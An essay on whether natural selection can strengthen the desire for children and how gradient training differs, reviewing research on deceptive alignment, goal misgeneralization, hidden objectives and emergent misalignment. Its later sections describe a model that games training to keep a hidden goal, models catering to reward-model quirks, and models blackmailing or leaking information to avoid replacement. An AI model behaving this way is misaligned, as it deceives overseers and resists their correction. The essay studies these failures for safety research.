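Contraception has therefore started a natural test of whether selection can strengthen an abstract goal. Nearly everyone in these populations understands what having a child means, and most people can act on a wish to have one or avoid one. It is less certain that genetic differences affect the desire for children and that people who feel it more strongly leave more descendants, and selection requires both. The test has also barely begun, since the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, fewer than three generations ago.

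### Twin studies of family size

Most of the genetic evidence is about how many children people have, not how many they want. Much of it comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the variants that differ between people. A simple estimate of heritability is:

h² = 2(r₁ − r₂)

Briley, Tropf and Mills (2016), in *What Explains the Heritability of Completed Fertility?*, report that among American twins, the correlation in number of children was 0.35 for identical twins and 0.21 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.28. For British women the correlations were 0.46 and 0.24, and the full model put heritability at 0.47. These estimates assume that identical twins don't lead more similar lives than fraternal twins for reasons other than their genes. If identical twins are closer friends and one tends to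 have a baby soon after the other does, the estimates are too high.

In 1999 Hans-Peter Kohler, Joseph Rodgers and Kaare Christensen compared Danish twins born before, during and after the fall in the country's birth rate. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) summarises the results. Among women born between 1870 and 1910, the heritability of fertility rose from close to zero before the fall to between 0.4 and 0.5 during it. It was still substantial among twins born between 1953 and 1964. In these younger groups, according to the review *Fertility in Advanced Societies*, genes seemed largely to outweigh the twins' shared family environment.

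In 1996, the sociologist Richard Udry predicted that as social control over childbearing weakened, genetic differences between people would have more influence on how many children they had. The Danish results fit his prediction, but the genetic differences that began to matter could have affected the desire for children, ambition at school or care with contraceptives.

French data don't show the same trend. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that the link between the size of the family a woman grew up in and the size of her own was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s. Both genes and upbringing contribute to this link, so heritability could have stayed the same while the influence of upbringing declined.

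Selection also depends on later generations, and growing up in a large family might make each child less likely to have children. Zietsch, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2014), in *Perfect genetic correlation between number of offspring and grandoffspring*, looked for such a trade-off among 16,268 Swedish twins born between 1915 and 1929. Heritability was 24% for number of children and 16% for number of grandchildren. The genetic correlation, which measures how far the same genetic differences affect two traits, was 1. So the genes that led people to have more children also led them to have more grandchildren. *Social and biological determinants of reproductive success in Swedish males and females* (2009), a study of Swedes born in the same years, also found no trade-off.

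If the same holds today, wanting children is enough to give people more grandchildren too. But the Swedish twins had most of their children before the pill was available, although many couples were already limiting their families by other means.

### Genes that affect family size

Twin studies don't identify particular genes. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf, Stulp and colleagues, 2015) moved closer to doing so by estimating how much common genetic variants affect number of children and age at first birth among women in the UK and the Netherlands. Its method compares people who aren't related, so it doesn't depend on the assumption about twins' lives.

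A genome-wide association study tests many genetic variants separately to find places in the genome where people with different variants also differ in some trait. In 2016, Nicola Barban and colleagues combined such studies, with 343,072 people in all. They found three main places connected with number of children, according to *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*. In *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection*, Mathieson and colleagues (2023) used data from 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 places connected with number of children or with childlessness.

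Several of these places in the genome also affect the timing of puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis or the age at menopause, so they could easily change how many children a woman has without changing how many she wants. Endometriosis, for instance, often makes it harder to conceive.

Some of the same places in the genome also affect age at first birth, which is more ambiguous because people who badly want children may start sooner. *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness* describes a genetic score that adds up many variants linked to a late first birth. Each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with about 1.25 times the odds of remaining childless. Some of the variants may weaken the desire for children, while others may keep people in education until their late twenties.

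Briley and colleagues used data on 2,606 pairs of twins to study which traits connect genes with family size. The data included personality, cognitive ability, education, and age at first marriage and first birth. Together these traits accounted for all the genetic variation in family size in both countries studied. In the American sample, genes accounted for 30% of the total variation in this analysis. Of those 30 percentage points, 17 came from the timing of marriage and birth alone, 8 from personality, ability and education acting through timing, and 5 from those three acting in other ways. Genes for high agreeableness and low conscientiousness went with more children, although the result for conscientiousness was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

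This doesn't show that the desire for children has no effect, because the researchers had no measure of it. Someone who wants a family may marry early, and the analysis would then count the effect of that desire as an effect of timing. The measure of timing also overlaps with family size, because the researchers gave childless Americans over 50 an age at first birth of 50. A late "first birth" could therefore mean that the person never had a child.

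### Studies of the desire itself

Infertility and accidental pregnancy can leave people with fewer or more children than they want, so the desire for children and the number of children can have different heritabilities. *Stability and change in personal fertility ideals among US women* sets out a model from 1994 in which unconscious dispositions lead to conscious desires, desires to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Genes could affect any of these steps. A gene that makes people better at carrying out their intentions might increase births among people who want children without making anyone want them more.

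Few genetic studies have asked people about their desire for children. Collins and Page cite one from 2000, by Rodgers and Debby Doughty, which used an American survey that included relatives. It found heritabilities between 0.24 and 0.76 for desires, ideals and expectations about having children, compared with a median of 0.33 for fertility. The range is too wide to show how strongly genes affect the desire. Expectations are also a poor measure of desire, since many people expect to have fewer children than they would like.

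According to Briley and colleagues, a 2010 study by Warren Miller and colleagues found that genes affected how many children people wanted, and that some of the same genetic influences affected how many they had. Selection on the desire requires this kind of overlap. But the overlap can arise even if the desire doesn't cause the births. A trait such as agreeableness could make people want more children and also make them more attractive as partners. And people who state their preference after becoming parents may adjust it to the family they have.

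These studies also measure how many children people want rather than how strongly they long for a child. A woman who desperately wants a baby but is content with one will leave fewer descendants than a woman who calmly plans for three. Where contraception is common, selection may therefore strengthen the desire for a large family more than the longing that surveys of baby fever measure.

### The breeder's equation

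Animal breeders use a simple equation to predict how much a trait will change in one generation of selection:

R = h²S

R is the change in the average. S, the selection differential, is the average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average among all adults.

When the trait is family size, S is positive whenever families differ in size. Imagine two families, one with one child and the other with three. The average family has two children, but three of the four children come from the larger family, so the average child comes from a family of 2.5. S is therefore 0.5. In general, if m is the mean family size and V its variance:

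S = V/m

If family size has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, the selection differential, S, is 1. With a heritability of 0.2, the response to selection, R, is 0.2, so average family size should rise from 2 to 2.2 children in one generation if nothing else changes.

The Americans in Briley and colleagues' data had 2.09 children on average with a standard deviation of 1.60, so the selection differential S, which is the variance divided by the mean, was about 1.2. The British women had 2.05 with a standard deviation of 1.19, so S was about 0.7. Multiplying S by the heritability in each sample gives an expected rise of about a third of a child per generation in both.

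The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The heritability of 0.2 includes only genetic effects that add up one by one. Some effects depend on a particular combination of genes. Identical twins share the whole combination, but parents rarely pass it on intact.
- The genes that lead to large families in one generation also do so in the next. This is doubtful when the way people live is changing quickly. Danish heritability changed considerably within a few decades, and Collins and Page note that the genes involved may differ between countries.
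- Children from large families survive and have children of their own as often as other people do. The Swedish studies support this.
- Parents influence their children's family size only through genes. If large families also teach their children to want large families, the rise will be faster.
- Everyone has children at about the same age. If people with large families start earlier, their generations are shorter and the change takes fewer years.
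- Heritability and the spread of family sizes stay the same. This matters mainly for predictions over several generations.
- Nothing else shifts the average, including migration, housing costs, new contraceptives and new ideas about how to live.

The equation also does not include motives. Average family size could rise by 0.2 because people want more children, become more fertile or forget to take the pill more often.

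### Forecasts of a recovery

Some researchers expect selection to end low fertility. The United Nations' forecasting method assumes that once a country's birth rate has finished its long decline, it will fluctuate around a stable average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation. They used a heritability of 0.3 and assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The selection differential, S, is then always 1, so fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation, or 0.05 every five years. Over the 85 years of the forecast, that adds 0.85 children per woman in a country that has completed its decline.

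| Median forecast | UN method | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman, Europe, 2095–2100 | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| Children per woman, North America, 2095–2100 | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| Children per woman, world, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| World population, 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of culture. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, explains that people in the model may prefer one lifestyle but adopt another. At the start, 80% of people prefer a lifestyle with few children but can't adopt it until they see others living that way. Once such a lifestyle appears, it spreads and fertility falls. But people who still prefer large families have more children, who tend to inherit the preference, so high fertility eventually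 returns. Low fertility lasts only if new lifestyles that favour small families keep appearing.

Such lifestyles may well keep appearing. Collins and Page list women's entry into paid work, higher incomes and better contraception as past changes that may have lowered fertility, and suggest virtual reality as a possible future one. They argue that the growing part of the population has kept having children despite the earlier changes, so only a different kind of change could have the same effect. This is reassuring only if the people who resisted the earlier changes did so for a reason that also applies to the next one. For example, a couple who had four children because their church disapproved of contraception may have grandchildren who leave the church.

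Children don't always adopt their parents' way of life, which can prevent a recovery even when one group has large families. Suppose couples in a religious community have three children on average, but only 60% of the children keep to the community's way of life. Each couple is then replaced by 1.8 people who live as they did, so without converts the community shrinks.

Birth rates so far have not followed the forecasts. In *Fertility is going to go up* (2013), Collins argued that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a broad increase towards more than two children per woman. Instead, fertility fell in most of these countries, including the United States, where it went from about 1.86 children per woman in 2013 to about 1.62 in 2023.

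This is evidence against the timing of the forecast, but not against selection. If genetic change adds 0.2 children in a generation while changes in how people live subtract 0.5, average fertility still falls by 0.3. Collins and Page themselves say that cultural or environmental changes could delay the rise. But if selection is compatible with both rising and falling birth rates, birth rates alone can't show whether it is happening.

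### Selection for something other than the desire

Selection might restore fertility without making people want children more than they do now. Low conscientiousness is genetically linked to larger families, possibly because less conscientious people are more likely to forget a pill or have sex without a condom. Selection could then increase the number of unplanned children without strengthening any goal. The advantage of low conscientiousness would shrink if more people used contraceptive implants, which work for years without any attention.

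Selection could also favour early childbearing. A woman who has her first child at 20 has more time for a third or fourth than one who starts at 35, even if both want four. Genes that make people leave school sooner could therefore spread without affecting the desire for children. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* notes that people with a higher genetic score for number of children tend to have fewer years of education.

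These alternatives can operate alongside selection on the desire. With contraception, sexual desire alone produces fewer children, so wanting them should matter more. But carelessness with it also matters more, because a careless couple and a careful couple with the same sex life may now have very different numbers of children.

### How to detect selection on the desire

A version of the breeder's equation predicts how selection on family size changes a second trait, in this case the desire for children:

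R_D = r × h_D × h_F × σ/m

R_D is the change in the average desire per generation, in standard deviations. h_D and h_F are the square roots of the heritabilities of the desire and of family size, r is the genetic correlation between them, and σ and m are the standard deviation and mean of family size. In the earlier example, family size has a mean and variance of 2 and a heritability of 0.2. If the desire has a heritability of 0.3 and r is 0.5, the average desire increases by about 0.09 standard deviations per generation. If r is zero, it doesn't change, even if the desire is highly heritable.

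Comparing surveys of young people from 1990 and 2020 would not reveal a change this small, because culture changes the answers much more. Researchers would need to ask many people what they want before they have children, record their genes, and follow them until they have finished having children. Variants that strengthen the desire should predict more births, including when researchers compare siblings, who grew up in the same family but inherited different variants. If these variants became more common from one generation to the next, that would be direct evidence that selection was acting on them.

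The extra births would also have to result from the desire. If they did, the variants should mainly increase the number of planned children, and should still have an effect among people who use very reliable contraception. If the extra births were mostly accidents, carelessness would explain them better.

Finally, researchers would have to measure how much people enjoy being with babies, since selection could strengthen the desire for children by strengthening this enjoyment. Variants that affected the desire alone would be better evidence that selection can act on the goal separately.

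## How gradient training differs from selection on genomes

People who worry about advanced AI often cite humans as a warning, because selection for leaving descendants produced people who mostly pursue other things. How strong this comparison is depends on how similar selection is to training a neural network. The two processes differ most in what a single step changes.

### One step of each process

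A step of selection takes a generation. Suppose 10% of the copies of some gene are a variant that makes people enjoy being with babies slightly more, and this variant leaves 1% more copies than the others. A generation later, its share is about 10.09%. In that time, a woman who carries it grows a brain, learns what a baby is, and perhaps comes to want one. Her concepts and desires die with her, and her children have to form their own, with help from what the adults around them teach.

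Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second, it does so about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while selection updates the genes once. Selection can adjust how the brain starts out and what it finds rewarding, but nearly all the learning happens during life. Human culture preserves some of that learning. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 lasts from each generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

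Gradient training works on the network itself. A network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a picture of a maze, into an output, such as a move. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in the calculation, and its activations are the intermediate results for a particular input. At each step, a program works out how the score would change if each parameter were slightly larger, and then changes all the parameters at once:

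θ → θ + α · ∂J/∂θ

Here θ is a parameter, J is the score and α sets the step size. If raising the parameter by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.03, the slope ∂J/∂θ is 3, and with α at 0.001 the parameter goes up by 0.003. The next step starts from the same network, with everything it has learned so far.

| | Selection on genomes | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| What one step changes | How common each gene variant is | The parameters of one network |
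| What gives the change its direction | Some carriers leave more descendants than others | A calculation of how each parameter affects the score |
| Where concepts and values are | In brains, which grow and learn after conception | In the parameters, and the activations they produce |
| What the next step starts with | New brains that have to learn again | The same network |

A participant in the online exchange between Pope and James Payor said that evolution alters a blueprint, which grows into an agent that then behaves, while gradient training alters the agent itself.

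Turner's inaccessibility argument is weaker when applied to neural networks. Genes would have to specify in advance where a brain will store a concept, whereas the gradient calculation runs back through the whole network and reaches any parameter that affected the output. If a concept of trees helped to produce an output that scored well, training can strengthen its influence wherever it is stored, even if the engineers don't know where that is.

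### What carries over from evolution

Pope argued that gradient training acts directly on a network's values and thinking, which evolution could never do with a brain. Payor replied that no network has a separate part that holds its values. In Payor's view, training makes whatever small changes improve the results and, like evolution, does so regardless of how the network gets them.

Payor is right that a score based on behaviour can't distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. If the score depends on the lamp and nothing else can turn it on, a network that aims for light and one that aims for button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so they get the same score. A careful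 observer could tell from the ten-second delay that the reward comes from the lamp, and therefore which goal is correct, but the score can't favour either network.

Both processes also move in small steps, and each step usually has to bring some improvement. A network that pursues what the score measures by way of a proxy has to model how its actions affect the proxy and how the proxy affects the score, while a network that pursues only the proxy needs just the first model. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect networks to become good at pursuing proxies before they pursue what the score measures, if they ever do. Proxies also save computation. For example, a child who dislikes pain doesn't have to work out how a stubbed toe might affect its reproduction twenty years later.

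Payor also expected training to produce tangled structures that later training builds on rather than tidies up, as evolution does with existing organs. His evidence was that a language model trained only to continue text is hard to retrain to fill a gap in the middle, though it learns this easily if trained to do it from the start. He offered this tentatively, and one example about a skill is weak evidence about goals.

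Pope answered that values form within a lifetime, and evolution can influence them only through the learning process and its rewards. He said this had always been the important difference, rather than small steps or efficiency. He and Payor were therefore partly arguing about different things. Gradient training can adjust the parameters that encode a goal, as Pope said, but the score does not indicate which goal they encode.

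### Whether the human case is evidence about networks

Pope's 2023 essay is mainly about the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system's abilities could suddenly improve while the methods that had kept it well behaved stop working. He also concludes that people's failure to pursue inclusive fitness is no evidence that trained networks will fail to pursue what their developers intend.

One of his reasons is that each brain learns from its own surroundings, so a child who grows up with cheap sugar and contraception is a new training run on new data, not the same trained system in a new environment. Differences between modern and ancestral behavior therefore don't show what happens when a system finishes training and then meets something unfamiliar.

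Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers who know the cause have nothing to learn from those explosions. He thinks an AI developer could reproduce evolution's result only by creating a learning process whose rewards don't refer to human values, giving it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and leaving it unsupervised. He thinks learning within a person's lifetime is a much better comparison for AI training.

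*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that human evolution does provide some evidence about AI. If people had turned out to consciously pursue genetic fitness, everyone would have found that reassuring about AI, so the fact that they don't must be some reason for concern. The essay adds that Pope's own account offers little reassurance, because if a system's values depend on the details of its training, developers who keep changing those details should expect the values to change too.

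The objection shows that the human case may be very weak evidence. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Ancestral people had no concept of inclusive fitness, so they would have failed to pursue it whether or not gradient training tends to produce proxies. The desire for children is more informative, because ancestral people did have the concept of a child. Many people want children but also want sex for its own sake, so even a learner with the right concept can end up with mixed motives.

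Pope's point about separate training runs isn't decisive either. A woman who was thirty when the pill went on sale in 1960 had formed most of her values without it. If she then used it to have sex without conceiving, her adult brain was responding to a new option, which is fairly similar to a trained network processing a new input. But she could still learn from the experience, whereas many networks' parameters are fixed once training ends.

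Networks also have some indirection. The commenter who argued from grandchildren against the missing-concept explanation counted one layer of it, because training changes parameters while understanding happens in activations. Systems that reason in written steps before answering may have two layers. A system that kept learning after training would have more, because training would have shaped a learner without directly controlling its later values.

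Another commenter suggested that systems that write out very long reasoning already come close to meeting Pope's conditions. They do resemble what Pope described, because they do a great deal of work between updates. But reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, can make each written step more or less likely, whereas natural selection can't act on the individual steps of a person's thinking in a similar way.

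### Three ways a network could come to serve its score

Hubinger and colleagues ask what would happen if training went on for so long, on such varied tasks, that a network always did what scored best. They consider networks that search for actions that serve some goal of their own, which they call mesa-optimizers. Such a network would somehow have to take in the objective, meaning whatever the score rewards, and they identify three ways:

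- Internalisation: training changes the network's goal until it matches the objective.
- Deceptive alignment: the network learns what the objective is but keeps a different goal. It scores well because training would otherwise change that goal.
- Corrigible alignment: the network learns what the objective is, and training changes its goal so that it points to what the network has learned.

If the objective were having children, internalisation would be like being born with a complete desire for them. Corrigible alignment would be like learning what a family is and coming to value it, which is what genes would produce if they could attach value to a learned concept. A deceptively aligned network would be like a man who doesn't care about children but has them because his village drives out childless men.

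The paper illustrates deception with an agent that plays five rounds on a small grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. Training can change the agent only after the first and second rounds. If the agent goes to B in the first round, training makes A its goal, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three.

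This strategy requires a goal that extends beyond the next update, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. Animals have no such reason to pretend, because selection never changes the goals of a living animal. Gradient training acts on the agent itself, so it could produce a problem that evolution doesn't have.

In an analysis they call speculative, Hubinger and colleagues say they think there are more paths to deception than to either form of genuine alignment. A network that has a proxy goal and meets the three conditions has a reason to learn about the objective, and once it scores well for that reason, training has little left to correct. But deception takes extra computation, because the network has to look for chances to pursue its own goal.

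Their argument depends on whether a network understands the training objective before it forms lasting goals. In corrigible alignment, the network's goal points to its model of the objective, so it needs that model first. They worry that by the time a network has the model, it will already have a different goal to protect. A network that understood the objective before it had any lasting goals would be more likely to become corrigibly aligned.

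### Learning from reward before having the concept

Training can only build on what a network already detects, at least at first. The learning rule from the discussion of Byrnes shows why, if it allows for how strongly the network detects each feature:

Δw = η(s − y)x

The signal s is now the reward, x is how strongly the network detects a feature, and η is still the learning rate. The prediction y is the sum of each feature's value, w, times x.

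Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 for a coin, which is always at the end of the level. The network detects the end with strength 1 and the coin with strength 0.2, and the value it learns for each starts at zero. Because the coin's signal is a fifth as strong, its value grows a fifth as fast, and the coin adds only a fifth of that value to the predicted reward. Learning stops when the prediction reaches 1, with about 0.96 coming from the end of the level and 0.04 from the coin. If the network couldn't detect the coin, the coin's value would stay at zero.

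If some levels have the coin somewhere other than the end of the level, the end no longer predicts the reward correctly. With enough training, all the value moves to the coin, however rare those levels are, but much of it may stay with the end if training stops early. Real networks are more complicated, partly because training also changes what they detect, but experiments with game-playing agents have produced similar results.

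### CoinRun

In the best-known of these experiments, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few of them, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

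The team then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this "goal misgeneralization", meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to use them for the wrong goal.

They also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. In another game, a mouse searched a maze for cheese that was always in the top right corner during training, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the team let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

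It isn't clear that the CoinRun agent wanted to reach the end of the level. It had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the final wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Yet when the team made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 trials, away from where the critic's estimates were highest. A tendency to keep moving right explains this better than a represented goal of reaching the wall. The agent may also never have learned to treat the coin as a separate thing, much as Lettvin's frog failed to recognize motionless insects as food.

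A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels and again found that it didn't seek out the coin. A second agent, which used a method called Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, continued learning on levels with the coin away from the end, but got no information about reward there. The paper reports that this agent generalised correctly. An agent can learn from such levels that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but not which one earned the reward, so something in the method must have determined that.

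Langosco and colleagues' game with keys and chests is a better test of preference, because the agent had to deal with both objects. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It had apparently come to value keys for themselves, much as people value food.

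Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found something similar in a game where an agent earned rewards for apples and lost points when monsters caught it. Shields gave no reward but protected it from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step games, when monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone, while one trained on 100-step games did not. Shah and colleagues define a goal by behaviour alone, without requiring the agent to represent it, so these results are compatible with something closer to a drive.

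### Research from 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically how a proxy can survive training. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible. If 1% of levels separate the cheese from the corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop without correcting this behavior. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but not that it will happen, so it is consistent with how much a few randomly placed coins helped in CoinRun.

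Their remedy uses regret, the difference between an agent's score on a level and the best possible score there. A second program searches for levels where the agent's regret is high. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but high regret when it is elsewhere, so the program keeps moving the cheese. In theory, an agent whose largest regret is small will do nearly as well as possible on any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes failed. The approach also requires a reliable score on the unusual levels.

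Nothing in ancestral conditions worked like that program. Before reliable contraception, people could seldom separate sex from conception, so selection had few cases of such separation to act on.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the order of training matters. Their agents searched mazes for an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object, and 96 trained on one object and then another. The researchers then tested each agent on every pair from a set of 24 objects, giving it a choice between the two. The set included colours and shapes that the agent had never seen.

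The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the other pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in one of their mazes, where an agent trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So it's hard to predict which feature an agent will follow without testing that kind of agent.

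After training on the second object, the agents still valued features of the first, even when the second didn't share them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and the new feature less. For example, an agent that learned to seek red crosses and then red diamonds would value diamonds less than one whose first object had nothing in common with a red diamond. The learning rule above predicts this, because red already accounts for much of the reward and leaves little for the diamond shape to account for. Reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

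These were small networks in simple mazes, but the result supports the idea that early goals can interfere with later ones. Humans learn in roughly the order that causes this problem. A baby enjoys sweetness and warmth years before it has any concept of health or family, and by the time it does, those likes are well established.

### When the concepts come first

A large language model learns in a different order. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, including novels, arguments, medical advice and family histories. Concepts such as kindness and having grandchildren help with these predictions, so the model can form these concepts before anyone rewards it for being kind. Later training can then strengthen the existing effect of the concept of kindness on the model's answers, without having to create the concept.

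This removes one of the obstacles that selection faced, and it makes corrigible alignment more plausible than it would be for the CoinRun agent. The post that prompted the argument from grandchildren similarly suggested that, in principle, there should be a way to find a model's understanding of kindness and turn it up. The commenter took the case of grandchildren to show that a model can understand a concept without there being a way to do this.

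A model that has the right concept may also have others that fit the reward equally well. A model that can represent kindness can probably also represent what its grader would like to read. If kind answers always get high grades, both concepts predict the reward, and the learning rule splits the value equally between them when the model detects them equally strongly. To favour kindness alone, training would have to include correctly graded cases where the kind answer isn't the one a careless grader would like.

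## Whether training can instil an abstract goal in a language model

Developers shape a language model's values mostly by fine-tuning, training it further on a smaller set of examples after it has learned to predict text. Several motives could usually produce the behaviour in those examples. A model that learns to refuse questions about burglary may have acquired a rule about burglary, a concern for other people or a wish to please whoever is grading it. Researchers give the model cases unlike the ones it trained on to find out which motive it acquired.

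### The same examples with different reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, the same tastes in cheese but different reasons for them. Each copy first trained on artificial documents about how an AI model should behave. One copy's documents linked a preference for cream cheese over Brie to a general preference for affordable things, while the other's linked it to a liking for American culture. Both copies then trained on identical conversations in which an assistant stated its cheese preferences.

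Afterwards, the first copy tended to choose cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so the conversations strengthened a general value in each copy, even though they fitted both values equally well.

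A mere habit of preferring cream cheese would not have affected the choice of a car. Training therefore attached value to a learned concept, which Turner thinks genes can rarely do directly. A harder test would make the two values conflict, for example by offering a choice between a cheap foreign car and an expensive American one.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used documents and examples to give a model a hidden objective. The experiment involved reward models, networks that predict how highly people would rate an answer and so supply the reward in training. The team invented 52 odd preferences for reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, and trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude on documents describing them. They then trained it to cater to 47 of these preferences. It also catered to the other five, which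 it had encountered only in the documents.

If the model had learned only 47 separate habits, it would not have shown the other five preferences, so it must have connected the preferences through something more general. That could have been the goal of pleasing reward models. But the documents also described AI models that exploit such preferences, so the model may have been behaving like those models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the result in the second way, as a case where training on some of a character's traits brought out the rest.

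### Insecure code and its purpose

Fine-tuning can also change a model's general behaviour when nobody intends it to. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. When they asked it questions unrelated to code, it sometimes gave harmful advice or said that AI should rule over people. This happened in about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions. They called the effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and did not occur after training on secure code.

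In the most informative control, the user instead asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, such as a class on computer security, and the assistant supplied it. Models trained on these examples also learned to write insecure code, but they didn't become broadly misaligned.

So the flaws in the code can't explain the effect by themselves. An assistant that hides a flaw from someone who wants working code is careless or malicious, but one that writes the same flaw for a teacher is helpful. The models seem to have learned something about what kind of assistant would give these answers. Still, about four-fifths of GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions were not misaligned, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single malicious goal controlled everything it did.

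Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that even harmless examples can have this effect. Models fine-tuned on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, became somewhat misaligned, while models fine-tuned on popular tastes did not. The researchers suggest that the models perceive malicious intent in the data. For recorder solos, a simpler explanation may be that odd tastes don't fit the usual helpful assistant, so training on them moves the model away from that character in general.

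### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues also tested a way to stop a model from generalising an unwanted trait. They added a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) to the training examples, asking for the unwanted trait. They removed the prompt when they tested the model.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added prompt, it showed both traits in ordinary conversation. When the training examples included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but often still used capitals. When they included a prompt about capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

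The method also worked for models trained on insecure code. Models trained with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" were much less misaligned after the prompt was removed, but they still wrote insecure code. The same prompt worked for the unusual tastes and for a dataset of cheating on tests.

The researchers think the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model. A simplified case with two possible replies shows how this could work. At each step, training increases the log-odds of the reply in the example, z, by:

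Δz = η(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model already gives to that reply, and η is the learning rate. If the model would reply in Spanish 10% of the time without the prompt and 90% with it, the prompt makes the first step one-ninth as large. The capitals are still surprising, so the model continues to learn them.

A model might instead learn to show the trait only when it sees that particular prompt, whatever the prompt says, in which case any fixed prompt should work. Tan and colleagues tried one that closely resembled a successful prompt about insecure code but left out the part about errors, and it did not prevent misalignment. In another experiment, they first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. A similar prompt about Alice, who used capitals, had a weaker effect.

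The unwanted trait remains in the model. Models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt could still show broad misalignment in response to some later prompts, including one about the security of their code. They seem to have learned, at least in part, when to show the trait. These experiments trained models only on examples to imitate, without rewards.

### Training on documents that explain values

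The cheese experiment involved trivial preferences, but developers want a model to keep its values in more demanding situations, such as when it is reading through a company's email and learns that another system is about to replace it. In some tests of this kind, the model can prevent its replacement by blackmailing an employee or leaking information.

Li and colleagues trained models on documents explaining why an AI should not protect itself at other people's expense, then fine-tuned them on short conversations in which an assistant behaved that way. This reduced the rate of harmful choices in the email tests from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on examples of good reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result.

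The documents also let the models learn from fewer conversations. Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many to reach the same level of good behaviour. However, with enough conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did nearly as well without the documents. So explaining a value beforehand can replace many examples, but may not be necessary when examples are plentiful.

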